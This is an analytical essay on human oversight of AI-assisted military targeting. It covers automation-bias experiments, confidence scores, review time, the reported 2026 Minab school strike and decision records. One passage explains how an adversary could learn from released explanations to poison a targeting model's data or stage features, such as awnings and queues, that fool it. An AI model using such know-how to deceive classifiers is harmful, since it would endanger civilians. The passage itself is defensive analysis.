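The second experiment in *Black Box Warfare* gave participants more information about each recommendation. A reader summarising the paper in a comment on Schneier on Security describes this as three points of source data. According to the abstract, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky goes further, writing that more detailed information eliminated the gap between software and human intelligence officers.

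Shereshevsky describes the result in terms of willingness to approve strikes, so it is not evidence that explanations improve targeting decisions. Closing the gap would mean fewer good nominations were rejected if the nominations were sound, but more approvals of an unlawful strike if the building was a clinic. The gap could also close because extra detail made people more doubtful about the intelligence from human officers, and Shereshevsky does not separate this from greater acceptance of the software.

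According to the comment on Schneier's blog, approval rates were higher among men, political conservatives and participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary. None of these traits bears on whether a target is lawful, which is another reason not to treat approval as a measure of accuracy. The project had a different aim, however. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, 2025), which describes the planned work, asks whether decision-makers would defer more to AI or to human analysts. The experiment provides much better evidence on that question than on whether explanations help people catch mistakes.

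Experiments on Chen and colleagues' transparency model come closer, because they count responses to right and wrong advice separately. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 Australian students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could discover the vehicle, and local conditions such as rain. A program recommended one of the two vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

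For half the missions, the students saw only how much importance the program gave each factor, which roughly corresponds to Level 1 of the model. For the other half, they also saw its calculations and the predicted effects of local conditions (Levels 2 and 3). Among students who received no confidence information, the fuller display raised acceptance of right advice from 85% to 91%, but rejection of wrong advice only from 72% to 73%.

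Under-reliance therefore fell from 15% to 9%, while over-reliance stayed at about 28%. In every 100 recommendations, the students accepted four or five more of the 75 right ones and still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones. Unlike the change in the invented example, this is a real improvement, because the students agreed more often without making more mistakes. They also decided about a second faster and reported less mental effort. In targeting, though, the equivalent result would be that supervisors approve more lawful targets and the same number of clinics.

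The fuller display gave the students enough information to catch more errors than they did. If the program had left out the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph but still visible on the map. If it had got the effect of the rain wrong, the graph and the map showed different numbers. Students could find either mistake by comparing the two, yet they still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations. The display made correct advice easy to confirm, but students still had to check deliberately to find an error.

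Results vary between experiments. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes a study in which participants became better at both accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that transparency typically helps, but cites studies that found no benefit and one in which people used the advice less accurately because they became more inclined to agree with it.

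Part of the variation may come from how reliable people believe the system to be. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants knew the program's reliability in advance. Fuller displays helped them reject wrong advice from the less reliable program but not from the highly reliable one, possibly because they checked the reliable one less closely. Armed forces will want to field only systems with a good record, and fuller displays may be less useful for catching those systems' errors.

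Agrawal and Cleland-Huang went further, concluding from their study of search-and-rescue drones that explanations made automation bias worse. They showed 78 crowd workers one recorded mission each, about 90 seconds long, and showed seven people with drone experience all five recordings. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and started following it. Nearly nine in ten of the crowd workers who watched it understood what the drone was doing. But they answered only 23% of questions about the wider situation correctly, compared with 62.5% for workers who watched a drone correctly report mist. Five of the seven people with drone experience also believed that the object was a person.

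The experiment shows that people can follow a drone's actions and still miss its mistake. It doesn't show that explanations caused this, because every recording included some explanation. The recording with the imaginary person may also have been harder to judge, since it drew 10 of the 15 complaints about objects being hard to see on video. The closest to a proper comparison is between two recordings in which one of two drones wrongly reported mist. Viewers judged 39.5% of the situation correctly with short notices and 32% with detailed explanations. That fits the conclusion, but the groups were small and both received some explanation.

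### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the simplest thing to add to a recommendation, and Tatasciore and colleagues tested one under nearly ideal conditions. About half their students saw, with each recommendation, whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these terms meant 90% and 60%. The program's accuracy matched those figures exactly, with highly confident advice right in 45 of every 50 missions and somewhat confident advice right in 30 of every 50.

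These students clearly used the confidence information, but overall they did no better than students who didn't see it. They paid more attention to doubtful advice, but this gain was offset because they accepted more of the highly confident advice, including when it was wrong. With the fuller display, they rejected 75% of wrong advice when the program was somewhat confident and 67% when it was highly confident. With the basic display, they rejected 74% and 62%.

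The depot recommendation, with its score of 92%, would be a confident mistake. A high score encourages the supervisor to look less closely at every recommendation that has one, including the wrong ones. Calibrating the score would not solve this problem, because the students' scores were already calibrated.

Low confidence scores can also cause problems. In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, pilots received advice about ice on the aircraft along with a continually updated display of the system's confidence. They were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. But many rejected all low-confidence advice instead of checking it, including advice that was right.

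### Explanations in a language model's words

In these experiments the explanations were graphs, labels, short notices or source data. A language model's prose adds a further problem because it may misrepresent how the model reached its answer. The graph in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment accurately displayed the program's faulty calculation, so a careful student could find the fault. A text that cites the trucks but omits the database entry doesn't give readers that chance, so over-reliance could be higher than with the graphs, even among people who read every word.

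Some researchers have begun to test language models' explanations on human readers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, for example, tests whether readers can predict what a model will do. But a commander might correctly predict that the model would call the building a depot even without the trucks, and still not realise that the building is a clinic. An experiment relevant to targeting would give groups of supervisors the same wrong nomination with a faithful explanation, an unfaithful one or none, and count the approvals in each group.

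The length and difficulty of the text probably matter too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti for the view that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. A language model can easily produce either kind, such as a single reassuring sentence or ten pages that a commander won't finish reading.

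### Training and teaming

Nathan Wood doubts that operators have much need for explanations and thinks that how a unit combines people and machines matters far more. Wood's argument concerns AI systems that are opaque to their users, either because no adequate explanation exists or because people couldn't follow it. On this view, an armed force would do better to decide carefully which tasks to give the software, and to train people with it until they know when it fails, than to pay for elaborate explanations.

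The West Point results fit this argument fairly well, since cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, without seeing any explanation. But Kahn and colleagues did not assign anyone to receive training, so the results can't show that training caused the difference.

Other writers want to give explanation higher priority. Scott Sullivan, writing for the Lieber Institute, calls for armed forces to "reprioritize" it, and Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, make it the starting point for trust. Neither article replies directly to Wood. Trust is also a doubtful goal if explanations can raise it without helping people find errors. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, students trusted the program more with the fuller display but caught almost no additional mistakes.

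A controlled study from the National Intelligence University (2023), which trains American intelligence staff, offers a better reply. It found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI program gave more explainable recommendations. If that holds more widely, explanations help users as well as engineers. But the study also gives Wood some support, because people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms, and a good explanation will do little for an analyst who doesn't want to work with the software.

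Training and explanation also depend on each other. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment watched a 20-minute presentation and practised on 20 missions without help before they saw any recommendations. They then watched another presentation about the display, without which few would have known that a missing rain symbol meant an error. Training on the depot system would have to teach analysts that an old record can make several pieces of evidence look independent, and the display would have to show the record's age for them to apply that lesson. An experiment could separate the two effects by training half the participants and giving explanations to half of the trained group and half of the untrained group, but none of the experiments here did so.

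### Designs that prompt scrutiny

A different design might make people check explanations more closely. Kahn and colleagues, again drawing on Romeo and Conti, write that the most effective designs encourage critical engagement and independent verification. These designs work in different ways, and some have much less evidence behind them than others.

Supervisors could record their own judgement before they see the software's. An analyst who has already written "possible clinic" would notice the conflict before agreeing with the software's "ammunition depot". In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, every participant identified the aircraft before receiving advice. This may be one reason why few people followed wrong advice, but the experiment had no comparison group that skipped this step. A drawback is that people may defend a first answer because it is theirs, so an analyst who wrote "depot"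 too quickly could become harder to correct.

A more drastic option is to show the evidence and withhold the recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students on a similar vehicle task. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Some students saw only the basic map and figures, while others also saw graphs of the system's calculations, which sometimes contained errors. After each mission, the students with graphs judged whether the system's information was accurate.

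They were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them, which suggests that people examine information slightly more closely when nobody has told them the answer. But across all the students, those with recommendations chose the correct vehicle more often, 89% of the time against 85%, and decided about a second faster. The program itself was right only 82.5% of the time, so the students were improving on its recommendations. The graphs improved choices only in the missions with recommendations, although the difference in their effect between missions with and without recommendations was not statistically significant.

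That drawback may be smaller in targeting. The students in Gegoff and colleagues' study only had to decide which of two vehicles was better, and a recommendation saved them some arithmetic. For the depot, the recommendation also supplies the description "ammunition depot", which shapes how people interpret the rest of the file. A system could show analysts the image and records without that description, let them say what they think the building is, and only then reveal the software's answer. Gegoff and colleagues did not test that order, so its benefit is a guess.

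Showing supervisors contrary evidence is another way to keep them from simply agreeing with the software. The fuller display in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment included a mild form of this, a table showing which vehicle the program rated better and which poorer on each factor. Students could see where the recommended vehicle was worse, yet they rejected hardly any more of the wrong advice. One likely reason is that the table came from the same faulty calculation as the recommendation, so an error could affect both. For the depot, an objection generated from the nine-year-old database entry would be equally weak. A useful objection would need a different source, such as an aid organisation's list of clinics or a fresh look at the image by someone who doesn't know what the software concluded.

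Designers can also place the original evidence next to the claim, as Agrawal and Cleland-Huang did by including video frames in their detailed explanations. Some viewers looked at these frames instead of the live video. Viewers who looked no further were checking the system's conclusion against frames it had picked itself. On a targeting screen, a close-up of the trucks could have the same effect if it cropped out the queue.

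In the National Intelligence University study, participants who did not consider themselves experts were significantly more likely to accept an AI program's recommendations when the program presented them differently each time. A survey afterwards suggested that they accepted the recommendations deliberately. The recommendations concerned user-interface settings, which matter far less than targets, but the result shows that varying the presentation to keep people alert can make them agree more often. Designers would miss this effect if they measured only how long people spent on each screen.

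## How much a supervisor can check before a strike

Opening an original image, looking for a second source or writing down a first judgement takes minutes for each target. In a fast campaign, staff may have hundreds of targets to check in a day. How well they can check them depends on the pace of the strikes, the number of reviewers and how much vetting they finished before the rush began.

### The pace of strikes in Iran

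In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Maven, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, put the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The pace then slowed, as the average interval between targets shows:

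| Reported total | Period | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets | 24 hours | Under 87 seconds |
| 2,000 targets | 96 hours | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| 13,000 strikes | 38 days | 4 minutes 13 seconds |

These totals don't all measure the same thing. Officials have given 13,000 as the number of both targets and strikes, and Admiral Cooper told a Senate committee in May that US forces had used 13,629 munitions (The Intercept, 2026). Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Project Maven for a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day, or one every 17 seconds. That may be the number of targets the software can process rather than the number struck.

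Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small". He gave no figure, and the intervals in the table don't show how long each operator has, because many people review targets at the same time.

### What a person can read

The best-known figure for a single review, about 20 seconds, comes from Gaza. One of *+972 Magazine*'s sources said he spent that long on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to make sure the target was a man. A person reading ordinary prose at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute could read about 80 words in that time.

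The figure comes from one person's account of his own work. The Israeli military's account, Kahn and colleagues' doubts and the *Black Box Warfare* experiments all count against it, though an experiment can't show what happened in a headquarters during the war. Logs of how long each file stayed open could confirm or refute the figure, but the military hasn't published any.

If the account is accurate, lack of time can't fully explain the short reviews. The same source said he handled dozens of targets a day. Reviewing sixty at 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes, leaving most of a shift for closer checks. He may have had other work or seen no point in looking longer.

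Longer explanations become impossible to read at the pace of the first day in Iran. A reasoning trace of 2,000 words takes more than eight minutes to read. A thousand of them take about 139 hours, or roughly a full day of nonstop reading for six people. If comparing each trace with the images and records takes another ten minutes, the total rises to about 306 hours. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each read every trace, the reading alone takes about 417 hours.

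The staff savings that armed forces credit to Maven make this harder. Such work required 2,000 people in 2003, who could have split 139 hours of reading into about four minutes each. By 2022, the XVIII Airborne Corps did it with 20 people, who would each have to read for about seven hours and would have no time left in an ordinary shift to check anything.

### Targets vetted in advance

Staff may have spent far longer on a target than the pace of the strikes suggests. Armed forces distinguish *deliberate* targets, which they select and study in advance, from targets that appear during the fighting, such as a moving launcher. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the normal American process for deliberate targets. US Central Command keeps a list compiled over decades, military lawyers scrutinise it, and people look at each target again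 in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

Suppose 900 of the first day's 1,000 targets came from such a list. Staff had spent three hours on each of these over the years, plus five minutes on a final check. They found the other 100 that day and spent ten minutes on each. The average would be nearly three hours per target, which doesn't show how briefly staff checked the new ones. A supervisor or investigator would need the time spent on each target and the date of each check.

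The actual split between new targets and those already on a list is not public. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" the first day's targets, which suggests that many were new. Albergotti's sources say that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, while fixed ones come from the existing list. Both accounts could be partly right, since software can rank old targets as well as propose new ones. O'Connor cites an Axios report that Cooper had told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, which would fit a large stock of targets built up before the war.

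Early vetting gives people time to be careful, but it also gives the facts time to change.

### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the conflict known to operate Tomahawks. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, but unnamed officials have confirmed its involvement to several news organisations.

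The intended target was an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base on the same block. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base shared one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Ten years later, a database run by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, still listed the school as part of the base.

Several people and systems had information that could have exposed the mistake. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that an analyst had raised concerns as early as 2019, but that staff kept revalidating the site as a military target. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes to the site, but its findings never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. An image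 from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the school yard.

The databases also contained warnings that the intelligence was out of date. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war, according to two of the sources quoted in Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. A screen that showed only the age of the record would therefore have given these commanders little new information.

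But the warnings seem to have been general. Common Dreams, also relaying CNN's reporting, describes messages saying that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted". A commander who receives the same warning about much of a list can't tell from it which building is a school. The December image, placed beside the proposed aim point, would have been much harder to dismiss. There is no public evidence that anyone who approved the strike saw the image, so it is unknown whether it would have changed the decision.

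More time might have helped, but the site had also passed earlier reviews that were not rushed by a war. Someone had to compare old and new images, or pass on what the analyst and the surveillance tool had found. Under the normal process Albergotti describes, a reviewer who noticed an anomaly before the strike would have asked for image-recognition software to look for changes. It is unclear whether anyone made that request.

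The role of AI remains disputed. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled and checked the list. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer comparison of images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The surveillance tool's findings support part of that argument. But Albergotti wrote in March and relied largely on accounts of how targeting normally works. According to Crust News' summary, Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, old imagery and "an overreliance on AI".

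That report deserves more weight because it concerns the investigation itself, but "overreliance" could mean several things. Staff may have trusted Maven to catch outdated records, or a tidy ranked list may have looked more thoroughly checked than it was. No published evidence shows that an AI model identified the school as a military site. The database entry was wrong by 2016, a year before Project Maven began. The known facts support blaming an outdated record and the decision to proceed despite warnings, but they do not show how far AI made either worse.

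An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation report in April, according to members of Congress. A US official told Cohen that the delay since then was due to the need to investigate further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The Pentagon had still not released its findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime and called the failure to update the database more than "mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

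### Ways to make review fit the time

Short summaries are the cheapest remedy. At 80 words each, one person could read a thousand in under six hours. For the invented depot, even 40 words would be enough for the main problems:

> The database lists the building as a depot, but that was last confirmed nine years ago, and a wall and street entrance have been added since. Two of the four vehicles identified as trucks are delivery vans. About thirty people are queuing. No analyst has confirmed the building's use. Without the database entry, the score is 35%.

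A summary this good depends on earlier work, because software can copy the date and the score from the file, but somebody has to notice the queue and the vans. If a language model chooses what to include, it may leave out whatever determined the recommendation, as Young found with models' final answers. Fixed fields that software must fill in, with "unknown" where nobody has checked, are safer than free prose. But they would not have helped with the 2019 concern about Minab unless someone had attached it to the target's record.

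Another option is to review only the uncertain cases closely. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and reviewers spend half an hour on each of the 100 with the lowest confidence, or 50 hours in total. If those 100 include half the wrong nominations and the reviewers catch them all, 25 errors remain among the other 900. The depot, with a confidence of 92%, would probably be one of them.

Reviewers could also check a random sample of the cases the software considers safe. A sample of 50 from the remaining 900 would have about a three-in-four chance of including at least one error. Finding one would warn a commander that the sorting was missing mistakes, though the sample would not find most of them.

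Staff preparing for the war in Iran had to set priorities of this kind. In *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary of CNN's reporting for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 袁 (2026) explains that staff first updated records on missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets because these posed the greatest threat to US forces. Many lower-priority records stayed out of date, including the one for Minab. This order made military sense, but it meant that fixed buildings were checked least, and an old record can hide a change in a building's use. A rule meant to protect civilians would give priority to old records of sites near homes, schools or clinics. It would also have to hold back strikes that nobody had time to review, since otherwise the commander could proceed with them.

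A second model could check the first. If it caught 40 of the 50 errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound nominations, people would have to examine 135 cases, and ten errors would get through. That would be a large improvement, but the catch rate could be far lower if both models used the same bad record. Li and colleagues' jury of AI models performed poorly, which is a reason to measure the catch rate first.

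The check needs a source that the first model didn't use. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that some targeting experts hope for an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps that would send anomalies to a person. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), apparently drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made to Maven after Minab. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity near targets.

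Maven still can't correct the military's official databases, so unless a person corrects the record, another team opening it might not see an anomaly that was found for one strike. There are no public figures on how many errors the new checks catch. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error".

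Adding staff would give more people time to open the evidence, but that would help only if they know how to interpret it and can stop a nomination. Training them takes much longer than buying software. Meanwhile, Central Command's team of civilian harm specialists has shrunk from ten people to one, an official told The Intercept.

The remaining remedy is to limit the number of strikes to what people can review:

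targets per day = reviewers × working minutes per reviewer ÷ minutes per target

Twenty reviewers who each spend 600 minutes a day on review, at 30 minutes per target, can check 400 targets a day. A commander who wants more must add reviewers or openly accept less checking. Cutting the review to ten minutes would raise the limit to 1,200 without any new staff, so a cap on targets also needs a minimum standard of review.

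A cap also has military drawbacks. A strike on a launcher preparing to fire can't wait, and hitting many sites on the first day can prevent the enemy from moving people and equipment out of them. But a barracks or warehouse will usually still be there the next day, though the people and equipment inside may have moved. Feldstein argues that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success, and the war continued long after the first 13,000 strikes. When the target is a fixed building and its records are old, delaying the strike to check them seems well worth it in most cases.

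### When only seconds remain

These remedies help little against an incoming missile. In supervised air defence, as with Patriot in its auto-fire mode, the operator can only watch and intervene. A missile flying at 300 metres a second and detected 20 kilometres away arrives in 67 seconds. At 900 metres a second it arrives in 22 seconds, and the interceptor needs some of that time to reach the missile. An operator with ten seconds could read 40 words, but would have to look away from everything else to do so.

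Operators therefore need most of the explanation before the engagement. They need to know which speeds, heights and flight paths the software treats as signs of a missile, and which friendly or civilian aircraft might match them. During the engagement, a display can show the few facts most likely to contradict the classification. Two well-documented failures show why the presentation of these facts matters.

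On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's automated combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft and displayed them to the crew. The captain, not Aegis, decided to fire, after crew members reported that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

The ship's own recordings contradicted them. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the airliner had been climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. The large screens did not show its altitude, so crew members had to read changing numbers on smaller displays and work out the trend. Some later analysts think the captain may have added to the confusion by asking about the airliner under an old track number that by then belonged to a descending American plane.

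The captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. That is enough time to read almost 900 words, but he was also directing a fight with Iranian gunboats. The investigation suggested that stress and an "unconscious distortion of data" led the crew to see what they expected. The correct information was on the ship but did not change the decision. An arrow marked "climbing" on the main screen might have made the false reports easier to challenge.

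During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, the software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had also learned to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the aircraft's path changed.

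This crew had much less contrary information than the crew of the *Vincennes*. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had no direct link to headquarters or to the wider picture of friendly aircraft. An on-screen explanation that the object was descending fast towards the radar would have been accurate, but it could have made the mistake more convincing. A warning that a returning jet could fit the same description would have been more useful.

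In early April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after Patriot software wrongly reported a ballistic missile. When the crew readied its launchers as ordered, the system fired because it was in automatic mode. The operators needed to see what readying the launchers would do more than they needed to see why the software had reported a missile. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and called for more operator involvement and control.

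If a distant supervisor loses the link to an autonomous weapon, a live display cannot help, and the weapon must follow an instruction that someone chose before launch. It could abandon the attack, but then an enemy could stop the attack by jamming the link. It could also continue within its limits, but the supervisor could not react if a bus stopped beside the target. A commander therefore needs to see before launch what the weapon will do without a link and how long it may keep acting on its last instructions. An hour might be acceptable in open desert, while a few minutes could be too long beside a busy street.

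## Who may see the reasoning and what is kept for review

In 2019, the analyst who noticed changes at the Minab site recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official database from which the US military develops targets. The note therefore never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*. The people who could have stopped the strike apparently had no access to the note. The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

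Even with a better explanation on the screen, someone has to decide who may open the evidence, and someone has to store enough of it for others to work out later what happened.

### What each role needs

*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes *internal transparency*, which lets a military's own staff understand a system, from *external transparency*, which gives information to other governments and the public. Military staff need most of their information before or during a strike, while outsiders usually need theirs afterwards.

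| Role | What this person needs to see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or analyst | The original images, records and messages, with their dates and the model's known weaknesses | While preparing the nomination; during the strike, anything that has changed |
| Commander | The main evidence for and against the target, what nobody has checked, and a notice of any evidence hidden from the commander | Before approval, and until the last moment to call off the strike |
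| Legal adviser | Evidence of the target's military use that doesn't depend on the software, and the assumptions behind the estimate of civilian harm | Early enough to ask for more |
| Investigator | The complete decision record, the model's test results and a working copy of the model | From the first days after an incident, and for years |
| Legislator | Whether AI contributed, who was responsible, how often errors occur and what has changed since | At regular intervals, and soon after a serious incident |

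A legislative committee would learn a lot from the number of strikes that went ahead last year despite a warning that the intelligence was old. No single file contains that number. Legislators have no use for the depot's satellite image an hour before the strike.

### Classified sources

Intelligence agencies restrict information by source as well as by level of secrecy. A lawyer with a top-secret clearance may still lack permission to read messages from a particular phone tap.

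Suppose the depot's two messages came from such a tap and only the analyst may read them. The commander and the lawyer see a sanitised line: "Sensitive reporting indicates recent deliveries to the site." This protects the tap, but it makes the evidence look stronger than it did in the original because it hides that neither message gave an address and that the software had linked them to the building.

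Explanations can expose sources too. If the screen shows that the score rose just after a particular call, a reader can work out whose phone the agency is listening to. The explanation therefore needs as much protection as the most sensitive evidence behind it, and a system that combines many sources tends to produce explanations that few people are cleared to read.

A display could at least show how many items it is hiding and what the score would be without them. It could also name someone who has read them and has the authority to stop the nomination. A more careful summary, such as "Two messages mention deliveries but give no location", would show the weakness of the evidence while revealing little more about the tap. If nobody with the power to stop the strike is allowed to read the evidence, the commander should treat it as unchecked.

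### Systems a coalition partner built

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a fictional case. An Australian commander receives a recommendation from a partner country's model at 02:47, with a confidence of 0.94. The partner's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have spent sixteen hours building a picture of the target's movements. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise.

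The commander is responsible for acting on a recommendation from a tool that Australians "neither built nor reviewed". The article proposes five questions for the legal officer:

- Is the target lawful on evidence that doesn't depend on the AI?
- Does the proportionality assessment hold?
- Where did the data come from, and do any warnings apply?
- Do Australian rules permit the strike, whatever standard the partner uses?
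- What would the commander ask with ten more seconds?

Thirty seconds allows six seconds for each question. That is enough only if the answers are already on the screen, so the partner has to send more than a score. The Cove's article suggests flagging recommendations when the data comes from a partner or has no known origin, or when someone has recently updated the model. The flag would change what staff must document and when they must review the strike afterwards, but it would not stop the strike.

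A partner may refuse to share these details to protect its own sources. The commander could then check the target with Australian intelligence or decline to strike. Declining has real drawbacks in a coalition, but a score of 0.94 without provenance is no better a basis for an attack than the depot's 92%.

Partners' records can also disagree. In May 2018, the British government told parliament that its forces had killed one civilian in a strike in eastern Syria two months earlier. Dyke and Graham-Harrison (2023) found that the coalition's records of civilian casualties did not include that strike. If both partners had filed the strike under the same reference number, the gap would have been easier to spot.

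### What suppliers withhold

Companies that make language models often show customers a summary of the reasoning trace and withhold the raw text. OpenAI did this with its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Competitors can use raw traces to train their own models.

A commander may well prefer the summary because it is shorter, but an investigator needs the raw text. A shorter version can leave out important information, as Young's comparison of traces with final answers showed. Military contracts may give fuller access than commercial products do, but an armed force has to negotiate this access before it signs.

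Marijan wants contracts to require suppliers to document in detail how they developed and tested a system, along with its known limitations and biases. Marijan also warns that developers can "game" their own certification, so a buyer needs a way to check it. Trade secrets make this harder but don't rule it out. Inspectors with the right clearance could examine the model on the supplier's premises, or the supplier could deposit a copy with a third party, to be opened only after a serious incident.

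### What an adversary could learn

Marijan also notes that too much openness can show hostile actors how to poison a system's data or interfere with its operation. If an enemy obtained the explanation for the depot, it would learn that the software lists awnings and queues as signs of civilian use. It could then put an awning on a real depot and have people queue outside. An archive of thousands of explanations would be far more valuable to the enemy because it would reveal which features matter in general.

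The risk of disclosure depends on what is disclosed. A statement after the strike that the software had relied on an old database entry reveals little, because the enemy already knows what its own building was. The score at which buildings become targets, or the list of features the model looks for, stays useful to the enemy until engineers change the model. Even then, the enemy can learn something by watching what gets hit.

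### The decision record

A decision record contains what a reviewer would need to reconstruct one decision. For the depot, it might look like this:

| Field | What the system stores | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Input versions | The database entry as it stood that morning, the satellite image and both messages | What evidence was available |
| Model version and settings | The exact release of every model, its instructions, its thresholds and any random seed | Which software produced the result |
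| Output | "Ammunition depot", 92%, and the links between the messages and the building | What the software recommended |
| Explanation as displayed | A copy of each screen, with any warnings and a note of what each user could not open | What the commander could have known |
| Time on screen | Image open for 11 seconds, summary for 40 | The longest time anyone could have spent reading |
| Human action | Who approved, changed or rejected the nomination, and when | Who decided |
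| Stated reason | "Trucks present, recent deliveries" | Whether the decision relied on the wrong evidence |

Time on screen is only an upper limit on reading time, because a window can stay open while its user talks to someone else. The stated reason is the easiest field to fill with stock phrases such as "valid military target", which would give an investigator no useful information. Asking for the most persuasive piece of evidence would be more useful, as would asking for a reason whenever someone overrides a warning. For Minab, a record of each alert about outdated intelligence and the reason for dismissing it would show who had seen the warnings and what they thought of them.

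The system should keep rejected nominations too. Without them, nobody can calculate how often supervisors disagree with the software or judge whether they reject the right cases.

When staff have no time to type a record, they could speak it instead. The Cove's article proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence, the model's identifier and any warning about the data, and that the commander acknowledge each one before authorising the strike. If the headquarters records its radio traffic, this exchange becomes part of the decision record.

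Such a record could settle some of the dispute over Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, while the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. Both could be right, but the public doesn't know whether a model proposed the site or the software passed on an entry from the existing list, or what the person who approved it saw.

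People with something to hide may be able to change a record after a bad strike. One protection is a *hash*, a short code that software calculates from a file and that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. A separate office, such as an inspector general's, can keep the original codes and compare them later to detect tampering. This check can't show that the original entry was true. It also can't detect missing records, so auditors would have to compare the archive with the log of weapons fired as well.

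### Why rerunning the model is not enough

Rerunning a nomination when a question arises may not reproduce the original result, although it would be cheaper than storing more. By then, someone may have corrected the database, as in the earlier depot example, or the model may have been replaced. In September, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Rerunning a nomination from February in today's Maven could therefore mean testing another company's model.

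The same model can produce different outputs from the same data because language models often choose each token at random, in proportion to its calculated probability. If a model has a 70% chance of writing "approve" and a 30% chance of writing "collect more evidence", two runs will disagree 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Storing the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, removes much of this variation.

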